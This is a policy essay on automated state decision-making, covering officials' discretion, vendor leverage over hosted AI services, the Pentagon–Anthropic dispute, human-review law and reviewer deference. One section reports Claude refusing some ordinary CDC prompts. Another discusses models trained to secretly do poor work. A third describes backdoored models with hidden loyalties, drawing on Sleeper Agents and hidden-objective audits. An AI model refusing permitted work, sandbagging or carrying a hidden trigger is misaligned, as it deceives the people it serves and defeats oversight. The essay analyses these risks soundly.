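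The same officials first rubber-stamped detentions and later clearances. The clearances protected people from the platform far better than a formal appeal would have, but they came too late for those the authorities had already detained, and they depended on officials having more tasks than they could do properly.

Open refusal is probably easier to detect on such a platform than in a police station with paper files, where a file could sit in a pile for months, but a quiet favour is harder to detect than open refusal. The table shows what a supervisor could learn from an app with the tracking features found in Xinjiang.

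| What the official does | What the supervisor could see |
|---|---|
| Ignores the task | An unfinished task |
| Fills in the form without visiting | A GPS position far from the address |
| Visits and asks a leading question | A finished task |
| Visits, investigates properly and clears the person | A finished task, looking much the same |
| Clears nearly everyone for months | A clearance rate far above that of colleagues |

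If every official in a district clears nearly everyone, the method in the last row stops working because no official stands out. Supervisors could respond by checking the answers against phone locations and petrol purchases, which the platform already collected. It isn't known whether ELITE gives officers scores, but ICE could compare the tasks it assigns with the arrests that follow.

American police also resist data systems, though with much less at stake. *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2021), based on observation of a large police department and a criminal court, found that staff stalled and obscured the data these systems relied on. Some worried that managers would use the tools to watch them. An officer who ignores a score may be protecting a resident from a bad prediction, or may just want to keep working the old way.

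Officers who choose their own targets can follow their prejudices, and they leave little record of why they stopped one driver and not another. ICE's user guide presents ELITE as a way to prioritize "high-value targets". An up-to-date address could spare a family a raid meant for the previous tenants, and a platform that logged every filter and search would give an outside auditor better evidence than an officer's memory. These benefits depend on officers using the scores to avoid weak leads, but the testimony in Oregon suggests that at least some use them to find places with many weak leads close together.

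Machines have taken over only a little of the physical work so far. Police drones in some American cities, such as Chula Vista in California, can reach a scene before officers do, but they send back video and can't detain anyone. Xinjiang's checkpoints go further. One man told Human Rights Watch that an alarm went off when he entered a shopping mall a week after police had released him from detention. Officers still had to come and take him to a police station, where they explained that the list changed every day and agreed that he had better stay at home. If a gate stayed shut for anyone on the list, the police wouldn't need to send an officer, and no officer could let someone through as a favour.

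## What technology vendors can switch off, alter or refuse

Palantir's software helps ICE choose whom to pursue, OpenAI's models check food-import applications in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE has enlisted 17 companies for its FedAI platform. Governments that automate this way need fewer officials but depend on their suppliers. A supplier might refuse to take part in abuse, as an official might. It might also stop or change a public service for its own reasons, or because another government ordered it to.

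### The supplier's levers

Suppose the national housing-benefit service buys its AI model from a company that also hosts it on its own computers. The replacement times in the table are rough guesses for a service that has no substitute ready.

| Lever | What the company could do | Would the government notice? | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Shut the service down or slow it | A shutdown, at once; a slowdown could look like heavy demand | Weeks to months |
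| Updates | Install a version that decides claims differently | Only by testing, unless the change is large | Days if the old version is still available, otherwise months |
| Model behaviour | Train the model to refuse some tasks or do them badly | Refusals, at once; poor work, perhaps never | Weeks to months |
| Usage terms | Forbid some uses in the contract | Yes, before signing | Weeks to months, to find and test another supplier |
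| Access credentials | Lock out a person or an office | At once | Days for one mailbox, months for an agency |
| Specialist staff | Withdraw the engineers who keep the service running | A departure, at once; careless work is harder to detect | Months |
| Cost of leaving | Raise the price or demand other concessions | Yes | Months to years |

A refusal by the model itself is easy to notice. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public-health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If Claude had answered every prompt but done slightly worse work on some subjects, the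 CDC might never have complained.

A vendor's other powers are stronger when the vendor is hard to replace. Suppose the benefit service had 500 caseworkers deciding 30,000 claims a month, and kept only 50 after automating. The company gives a month's notice that it will withdraw its system, and a substitute takes seven months to install. For six months the remaining caseworkers can decide only 3,000 claims a month, so the backlog reaches 162,000. A service facing this will probably accept a higher price or a bad contract term. Keeping another supplier's model tested and ready would cost money every year but would make the threat of withdrawal much weaker.

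### The two Microsoft cases

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, whose office had obtained an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that Khan had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court and had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection.

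Both accounts can be true, because Khan could lose his mailbox while his colleagues kept theirs. It is unclear whether Microsoft or the court took the final step. Either way, an American company risks penalties if it serves a person under US sanctions, so the US government could disrupt a foreign official's work through a contract it wasn't party to. Khan could replace a mailbox quickly, but the court as a whole couldn't. In October 2025 the German press reported that the court planned to move from Microsoft's office software to openDesk, an open-source alternative.

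The other case began in August 2025, when the Guardian and two Israeli partners reported that Unit 8200, a military surveillance unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft ordered a review, and in September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry because it does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. An Israeli official said the decision would not harm the army's operational capabilities.

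That may well be right. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data elsewhere within days of the August article. Microsoft seems to have learned from journalists what its customer was doing. Smith said the company had respected the customer's privacy and examined only Microsoft's own business records, not the stored material. A supplier that keeps its promise not to read a government's files can't easily tell when the government breaks the usage terms.

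### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using dedicated versions called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two.

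Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called the concerns "understandable" but told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a company from its contracts, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions, unless it gave in within three days. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

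Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. As of September, Anthropic was the only American company to have received the designation, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

The Pentagon gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and wrote that the company had demanded a role in approving operational decisions. He later said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them for permission if it needed an exception to a usage limit. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, argued more broadly that a vendor able to withhold or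 alter important technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage, and that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public.

The general argument is reasonable, and an agency whose supplier hosts its model should worry about it, but Anthropic had less control than Michael's memorandum implied. It gave evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it can't access, alter or shut down a Claude model once the Pentagon has deployed it. It can't see the Pentagon's prompts either. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving.

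The same facts weakened the limits Anthropic was defending. If an office had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic couldn't have blocked it and probably wouldn't have known. The ban gave officials a stronger reason to object, but it would have worked only if the model itself refused, or if officials and contractors obeyed the contract or reported colleagues who didn't.

### Where the courts stand

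Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026, finding that the government had punished the company for criticizing it, had denied it a fair process and had exceeded one of the statutes. By then the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes, but not that it may impose sweeping penalties on one for its opinions.

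On 25 September, however, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled two to one that the government could label Anthropic a supply chain risk under the other statute. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). At the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao had suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of Anthropic were reason enough for the label (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

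The ruling depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology industry group that backed Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took the word to mean skilful control, with no bad motive required. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop deceptive subversion and that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits that the department considers unreasonable.

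The two courts also seem to have considered different kinds of control. Lin emphasized that Anthropic couldn't interfere with a deployed model, whereas Katsas was concerned with how Anthropic designs Claude, which it does control each time it trains a new version. Whether Katsas's concern is reasonable depends largely on how well the Pentagon's tests would detect a harmful change, and Lin found no discussion of this in the government's record.

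For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own work. Lin's order set aside other agencies' measures against Anthropic and the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with the company, and a government appeal in that case was still open in October. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the other case, which was still ongoing in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argues that without a rehearing, American companies risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

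Congress might settle the matter first. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that a defence bill in July contained language that would forbid designating a domestic company for declining contract terms. It is unclear whether that language survived.

### How long it took to replace Claude

Some civilian agencies dropped Claude almost immediately. On the day of Trump's order, the federal personnel office blocked access and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, announced that it was removing Anthropic's models from a shared AI platform. Claude was unavailable at the Treasury by the end of the following week. These agencies probably used it mainly as an assistant for staff, who could work without it or use another model.

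The Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Anthropic's Claude. On 5 March its chief information officer gave departments 180 days, until the beginning of September, to remove Anthropic's products. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the classified work would take a little longer. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean report based on the BBC's, confirmed on 6 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. It attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude, including Maven, a Palantir platform that the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence. It puts the delay at about two months, but the dates fit better with the figure of more than one month in Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026).

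Seven months is probably quick for a system this entangled. The Pentagon has a lot of money and was already expanding its work with Google, OpenAI and xAI. A benefits agency with one supplier and old software could easily take longer.

Anthropic's refusal also did the Pentagon little harm during those months, because Hegseth had ordered the company to keep providing its services during the transition and Anthropic couldn't have switched off the deployed models anyway. If Anthropic had hosted Claude itself, it could have cut the Pentagon off on the first day. Its position would then have been a much stronger check on abuse, and Michael's fears would have been much better founded.

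### When refusal is a check and when it is steering

Anthropic refused to let a government use its model for mass surveillance of citizens, much as people hope an official would. Hegseth called this an attempt to "seize veto power" over military operations. Amodei himself wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Nobody elected Anthropic or Microsoft, and a company that can refuse to help with surveillance can also refuse to help with a carbon tax that would hurt its owners.

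Officials can see a limit in a contract before they sign and can reject it, and legislators or journalists can argue about it if they see it. If a company secretly altered a model to favour some claimants, the government would have no such choice. Henderson objects, in effect, that the D.C. Circuit's ruling treats an open limit much like covert tampering. If the ruling stands, suppliers have less reason to state their limits openly.

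Governments can also use contracts to limit in advance what vendors can refuse. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit "any lawful use". A company can still decline the contract, but after signing it can object to a use only by claiming that it is illegal. The department's own lawyers will usually decide that question first.

Competition among suppliers makes a refusal easier to get around. Suppose a minister wants to use a model for something abusive and each supplier has an independent 50% chance of refusing. If only one company can do the work, the minister fails half the time. If any of four can do it, the minister fails only when all four refuse, about 6% of the time. Competition therefore helps a government whose supplier is trying to extort it, but hurts the people an abusive government is targeting. If the service instead needs all four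 companies, for example one each for the model, the cloud, the data and the payments, at least one refuses the abusive request about 94% of the time, but any of them could also block a lawful service.

### Hosted models, local models and open weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights private or share them under tight restrictions, while developers of open-weight models let anyone download them.

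| Arrangement | Who can change the model | Who can inspect it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company hosts a closed model | The company, at any time | Mainly the company; the government sees what goes in and comes out | The company or the government |
| A closed model runs on machines the government controls | The company trains new versions; the government decides when to install them | The government can test it, but may not be able to examine the weights | The government |
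| An open-weight model runs on the government's machines | Government engineers | The government and outside researchers | The government |

Claude Gov was closest to the middle row, but it ran through partner companies, so a cloud provider may have been able to stop it even if Anthropic couldn't. Similarly, when an open-weight model runs on rented computers, the owner of the computers can stop it even though its developer can't withdraw it.

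Open weights remove the developer's power to refuse, because whoever holds them can retrain the model to comply with illegal requests that the developer trained it to turn down. An open model would protect the International Criminal Court, since no foreign government could take the model away. But it would also help the minister who wants to cut off the north's housing benefit, who would no longer depend on a company that might have objected. The minister would still need engineers to retrain and run the model, and if they work for the state, some of the power to refuse returns to officials. There may be very few of these officials, since a handful of engineers could probably run a model for a whole department.

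### Hidden loyalties

A company, or one of its employees, could also train a model to secretly favour a particular person. The model would do ordinary work well and behave differently only when that person's interests were at stake. This would be worse than an openly obedient model, because the government would not know whose orders the model was following. Davidson and colleagues treat secret loyalties as one of the main ways AI could enable a coup.

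Researchers have deliberately built models with hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and they discovered the aim. The fourth team failed to find it with only the access that a customer of a hosted model has, which was to send prompts and read the answers.

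These experiments make hidden loyalties plausible, but they aren't evidence that any government has bought a model with one, and there seems to be no public case of it. Michael's memorandum raised the possibility of "hidden biases or backdoors" in Claude, but Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain how they could have got there. The three successful teams also knew there was something to find, whereas an agency would not.

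Ordinary testing can easily miss a hidden rule that is rarely triggered. If the rule affects one claim in 100,000, a test of 10,000 randomly chosen claims has only about a 10% chance of including an affected claim. Testers can improve their chances by choosing cases in which somebody powerful could gain, provided they guess the right person. Open weights help testers examine the inside of the model, but developers often release the weights without the training data.

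### How few companies governments buy from

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A common measure of concentration adds the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares, and American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when the total exceeds 1,800. Four equal shares give a total of 2,500, and the three equal shares left after Anthropic's removal give about 3,333. These totals are only a rough guide because they are based on spending limits under one set of agreements, not actual purchases across the department.

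Civilian agencies buy from much the same companies. In August 2025 the GSA reached government-wide agreements that offered OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for a dollar per agency for the first year, and a similar agreement with Google for less. The Anthropic agreement covered Congress and the courts as well as the executive. At these prices an agency has little reason to compare suppliers, and by the time the price goes up, its staff may have built their work around one product. Central purchasing gives the government more bargaining power than a small agency would have alone, but it also made it easy for Trump to remove a supplier from many agencies at once. The GSA took Anthropic's models off the shared platform within hours of his order.

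Contract lists probably understate how much agencies depend on the same few models. The Pentagon used Claude partly through Palantir's Maven, and other defence contractors sold products containing Claude or built with it. An official reading the list would see several suppliers and might not realize that they relied on the same model. On 2 March, three days after Trump's order, the Department of Health and Human Services was still telling its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

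## What the law requires of human review

Anthropic's terms could stop officials from misusing Claude only if the officials obeyed them. Some governments have gone further and made rules that keep people involved when software decides about someone. These rules work in four main ways:

- The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions.
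- British law now allows most such decisions but lets the person affected ask for a human afterwards.
- The EU's AI Act will require companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them.
- Germany, Finland and Canada let agencies automate decisions under set conditions.

Nearly all of these rules protect the person whose case is being decided, and they do much less to stop a minister from changing the result for everyone.

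### The European ban and its exceptions

According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), Article 22 of the GDPR applies when a decision about an individual is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on that person. A decision to refuse someone a housing allowance meets these conditions if no official took part in it.

The ban has exceptions for decisions that the person explicitly consents to, that a contract makes necessary, or that a law authorizes. Governments mostly need the legal exception, because claimants have no contract with a benefits agency and can't freely refuse consent if they need the money. Article 22 guarantees the right to human intervention, to state a view and to contest the decision under the consent and contract exceptions, but for decisions authorized by law it requires only that the law include "suitable measures" to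 protect people. A parliament that lets an agency automate its decisions therefore also has a good deal of say over how much human review claimants get.

The ban is also easy to neglect, as the long-missing legal basis for Norway's housing allowance shows. (Norway applies the GDPR although it isn't in the EU.)

Article 22 may not survive in its present form either. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objected that the European Commission wants to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. The member states seem less keen. An early draft from the Council, where they negotiate, appeared to have dropped the change to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. The member states agreed their position on the wider data package on 21 October, according to the Council of the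 EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament is due to settle its position in February 2027 and will then negotiate with the Council, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

### When a score counts as the decision

An agency might try to avoid Article 22 by having software recommend a result and an official accept it. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision.

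The court disagreed. National Law Review explains that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Verfassungsblog notes that the court relied on the referring German court's account that a low score almost always led to a refusal. Had the court ruled otherwise, the bank could have said that a person made the decision, while SCHUFA said that it had made none.

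The reasoning probably matters for governments too. If officials accept nearly all of the software's recommendations, a claimant who is refused could argue that the recommendation was the real decision. The agency could answer that its officials examine every file and usually agree with the software. A court might also distinguish a recommendation used within one agency from a score that one company sells to another. But it could then ask whether the official had really decided anything, and might reach the same result.

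A court applying the reasoning of the SCHUFA judgment would look at how ICE officers use ELITE's scores, so it matters less that Homeland Security calls the software an address tool.

### Oversight by design in the AI Act

The AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, and it does the same for many uses in policing and migration. Article 14 covers human oversight. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider has to supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it:

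- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse a result;
- stop it safely.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to look at every claim, and it sets no minimum review time or number of cases to review. Suppose an agency assigns one overseer to a system that decides 30,000 claims a month. Even if the overseer spent 150 hours a month only on reviewing claims, each claim would get 18 seconds. A regulator might well find that inadequate, because oversight must be proportionate to the risk.

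The EU AI Act sets a minimum number of human reviewers for one use of AI. If a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This explicitly requires people to cooperate, but only on single matches, not on changes to the system. EU or national law can waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation, if two checks would be disproportionate.

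None of this applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for benefits, policing and the other uses listed in the Act's third annex. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that starts using an AI system in November 2027 could therefore have more than two and a half years before it has to comply.

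The delay was mainly due to a lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

Even then, the Act may not cover most of the decisions that governments automate now. Its definition of AI is meant to exclude software that only follows rules people wrote, so it probably doesn't cover Norway's automated housing allowance decisions or the 121 million decisions that Swedish software made in 2019. The boundary isn't entirely clear, because the 2026 regulation lists expert systems, along with agentic AI, among the types of AI that inspectors may have to assess.

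### Review on request in Britain

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but replaced it on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. An organisation that makes a significant decision this way has to tell the person about it and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The rules for sensitive data, such as health records, remain closer to the old ban on such decisions. A disability claim is therefore harder to automate than a housing claim, although a law can authorize the automation where there is a substantial public interest.

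*Humans in the lead* (2026), LOTI's report for London's public sector, points out that under these rules human involvement determines whether a decision is solely automated and is also a safeguard that organisations must provide. If an official is meaningfully involved from the start, the claimant loses the special right to ask for a human later, though other duties of review and transparency often still apply. An agency therefore has a reason to describe a brief check as meaningful, although LOTI says review must be more than a token gesture.

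The Act lets ministers make regulations declaring that a particular kind of involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful. If they declared that clicking "accept" was enough, every claimant whose case an official had clicked through would lose the safeguards at once. This power gives ministers control over who gets the safeguards, but its use is fairly visible because Parliament has to approve the regulations. An edit to the agency's software, by contrast, might go unnoticed outside the agency.

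### Permission with conditions

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an agency issue a decision entirely by machine only if a legal provision allows it and the law leaves the agency no discretion or room for judgement. The section would therefore not allow an AI agent to make a discretionary decision about a family on its own, even if it weighed the family's circumstances better than most officials.

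Finland's 2023 rules are similar. An agency can automate a decision if the case needs no individual consideration, or if an official has already dealt with the part that does. The software has to follow rules that people drew up beforehand, which an AI agent that works out its own steps could hardly do. Anyone the software refuses must generally be able to object free of charge, and a person has to decide the objection. The agency also has to document the process and formally decide to use it.

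Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, first issued in 2019, bases its human review requirements on how much harm a decision could do. Federal departments answer a questionnaire that places each system on one of four levels. A person has to make the final decision at the upper two levels, while software may decide alone at the lower two.

American guidance also asks more of agencies when the stakes are higher. In April 2025 OMB, the White House budget office, told agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, to arrange suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, to offer people a timely human review and an appeal. Because this is guidance and not a statute, a refused claimant can enforce little of it in court, and a president can replace it without Congress.

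Australia's reforms after Robodebt focus more on the system as a whole. In 2023 the Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review. It also recommended that agencies open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts, and that a public body have the power to audit automated decisions. The government began consulting on a framework in November 2024. A separate privacy reform, due to take effect on 10 December 2026, requires organisations to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs. That reform doesn't entitle people to a human decision.

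### One refused claim in three countries

Suppose British, German and Canadian agencies all use the same software for housing benefit. It rejects the taxi driver's claim because a cousin is registered at the flat and the cousin's income puts the household over the limit. The cousin sleeps there only two nights a week. In Germany, a version of section 35a written for social benefits allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. The agency must also consider relevant facts from the claimant that the software would otherwise miss.

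| Situation | Britain | Germany | Canada, if the benefit is federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver doesn't mention the cousin's nights | Nobody has to look before the refusal | Nobody has to look, unless something else in the file calls for it | An official decides if the system is at an upper level; otherwise nobody has to look |
| The driver explains them in the application | Nobody has to look before the refusal | The agency has to consider the explanation, which in practice probably means an official | As above |
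| The driver contests the refusal | A person has to look if the driver asks for one | An official would normally reconsider it | The department has to explain how to challenge it |
| The driver does nothing | Nobody has to look | Nobody has to look again | Nobody has to look again |

The German rule seems best suited to this mistake, because the driver's explanation can bring in an official before any money is lost. It doesn't help a driver who doesn't know that the cousin's nights matter. In Canada, the answer depends on how the department scored its own system. A refused housing benefit might count as a moderate setback that a later payment can put right, or as a serious harm if the driver is evicted first.

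### Police and intelligence services

The police fall under a separate EU data-protection directive, which also bans solely automated decisions that harm someone unless a law authorizes them. That law must provide at least a right to human intervention, so on this point the written rules are stricter for police than for benefits agencies.

Britain's police rules include a similar right, with an exemption. Police can withhold the information and the other safeguards if this is necessary, for example, to avoid harming an investigation or to protect national security. They then have to reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The suspect may never learn of the decision, but a person has to review it even if nobody asks, which the law doesn't guarantee for the taxi driver. If the suspect doesn't know about the decision, only an inspector or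 a court can find out whether the review happened.

The test for British intelligence services is much weaker. A decision counts as entirely automated only if the process offers no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The restrictions would apparently not apply if an analyst could have rejected the result but never opened the file.

The GDPR does not cover national security, and the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Canada's directive and OMB's guidance also exempt national security systems. There are real reasons for secrecy, since telling suspected spies their scores would defeat the purpose of scoring them. But the exemptions cover many of the functions that a leader trying to hold on to power would most want to control. By contrast, Germany's Constitutional Court required parliaments to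 set the main conditions for police data analysis themselves.

### A rule that changes for everyone

An individual right to human review protects people poorly against a change in the software. Suppose an administrator adds a rule that wrongly refuses 10,000 claims from the north, and 4% of those claimants ask for human review. Even if the reviewers reverse every refusal they see, 9,600 people still go without the money. The British safeguards entitle each claimant to contest their own decision, but they don't oblige the agency to correct the rule for everyone else, though a court judgment might do so months later.

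None of these human-review rules limits how many government functions can depend on one organisation, model or administrator. Data-protection law places its duties on a "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data. One ministry could be the controller for every benefit in the country, and it would owe each claimant the same explanation and review as a small agency would.

A few of the rules make it harder to change a system. Germany and the GDPR require a legal basis before an agency can automate decisions like these, so a minister may first need parliament's approval. After that, the agency can usually change how its code interprets the law without further approval. A Canadian department has to update its published assessment when a system's functions or scope change. In Finland, the formal decision to start using a process at least establishes who is answerable for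 it.

Under the AI Act, an older system becomes subject to the full high-risk rules if its design changes significantly. The extra sentence about proof of residence for northern applicants may not count as a design change at all.

The 2026 regulation also makes the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the sole supervisor of many systems whose provider developed the underlying model. The office can inspect premises, demand access to the system and impose fines, and no national minister can give it orders. But this supervision covers the company that supplies the system. An agency that only uses the system normally remains under a national authority, which is supposed to be independent but depends on the agency's own government for its budget.

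## Whether human reviewers correct the machine

Laws on human review mostly assume that a person who looks at an automated result will notice if it is wrong. A reviewer could protect people by finding mistakes in single cases, such as the taxi driver's wrongly counted cousin, or by noticing that someone has redirected the whole function, for instance to slow down every claim from the north. Researchers have mostly studied how well reviewers find single mistakes, with mixed results. There is much less evidence about whether reviewers notice a redirected function, which matters more for who controls the state.

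### Twenty-two seconds a case

A reviewer with six working hours to check 1,000 automated decisions has just under 22 seconds for each. If 3% of the decisions are wrong and the reviewer finds a fifth of those, the reviewer corrects six mistakes and misses 24. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, has said that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi 2025, in *Green*).

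The work is also monotonous. The reviewer sees a wrong decision about every 12 minutes and recognizes one an hour. Agreeing with the software is right 97% of the time, so it easily becomes a habit. More accurate software could strengthen the habit. If only 0.3% of decisions were wrong and the reviewer still found a fifth of those, they would make three corrections in a week of 5,000 decisions.

Reviewers who spent ten minutes on each decision would probably catch far more mistakes, but the agency would need 28 of them rather than one, which would use up much of the saving from automation. The agency could instead keep one reviewer and choose which decisions that person reads. The table is based on the assumptions that a reviewer with ten minutes per decision finds 80% of mistakes, and that the 36 decisions the software rates as most doubtful contain half of all the mistakes.

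| What the reviewer reads in six hours | Time for each | Mistakes corrected, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 decisions | 22 seconds | 6 |
| 36 decisions chosen at random | 10 minutes | About 1 |
| The 36 most doubtful decisions | 10 minutes | 12 |

Reviewing the doubtful decisions works best here, but only if the software can identify them. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data-protection supervisor (EDPS), warns that automated systems often can't detect their own limits and may not refer a case to a human even when they register high uncertainty. Whoever sets the threshold for referral also decides which cases the reviewer sees. An administrator who wanted to hide an improper rule could have the software rate the resulting refusals as certain.

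### Why agreeing is easier

Extra time helps little if the reviewer has no independent information. Someone who sees only the data the software used can check the arithmetic, but not whether a person recorded at an address really lives there. People also defer to the software when they feel unqualified to argue, and expertise doesn't fully prevent this. The European Data Protection Supervisor cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience.

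Most systems also make it quicker to accept a result than to change it. Suppose overriding a result takes five minutes because the reviewer has to write down a reason. A reviewer who spotted all 30 mistakes would spend two and a half hours correcting them, leaving 13 seconds for each of the other 970 decisions. A reviewer with a daily target would therefore have a reason not to look for mistakes.

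The reviewer may also expect more blame for a mistaken override than for a mistaken acceptance. The software's designers and the managers who bought it share responsibility for a wrong result that the reviewer accepts, but the reviewer alone is responsible for overriding a correct one. If a mistaken override caused the reviewer four times as much trouble as a mistaken acceptance, a reviewer who cared only about avoiding trouble would override only if the software was more than 80% likely to be wrong.

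### Job centres in Poland and police stations in Spain

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. The software took the answers to eight questions from existing records, and a caseworker entered 16 more during an interview. A secret formula then proposed a profile. The caseworker made the final decision and had to justify it only if it differed from the proposal. Across the country, staff changed fewer than 4% of profiles, and one estimate puts the share at 0.6%.

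The 22-second reviewer, who corrects six decisions in 1,000, would have the same 0.6% override rate as the Polish caseworkers. But the caseworkers had interviewed the person, so a lack of information can't be the main explanation for their rate. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that staff were critical of the program but still reluctant to override it, partly because of the policy itself and the way their offices worked. *How Context Matters*, a 2025 article on the same system, argues that earlier research concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected such causes.

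Some caseworkers got around the software without openly correcting it. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) reports that many clerks treated the software's answer as final, while others adjusted the profile to fit the unemployed person's expectations. A caseworker who chooses answers to produce a particular profile has in effect overruled the software, but this appears in the statistics as agreement. The official override rate therefore probably understates the staff's influence.

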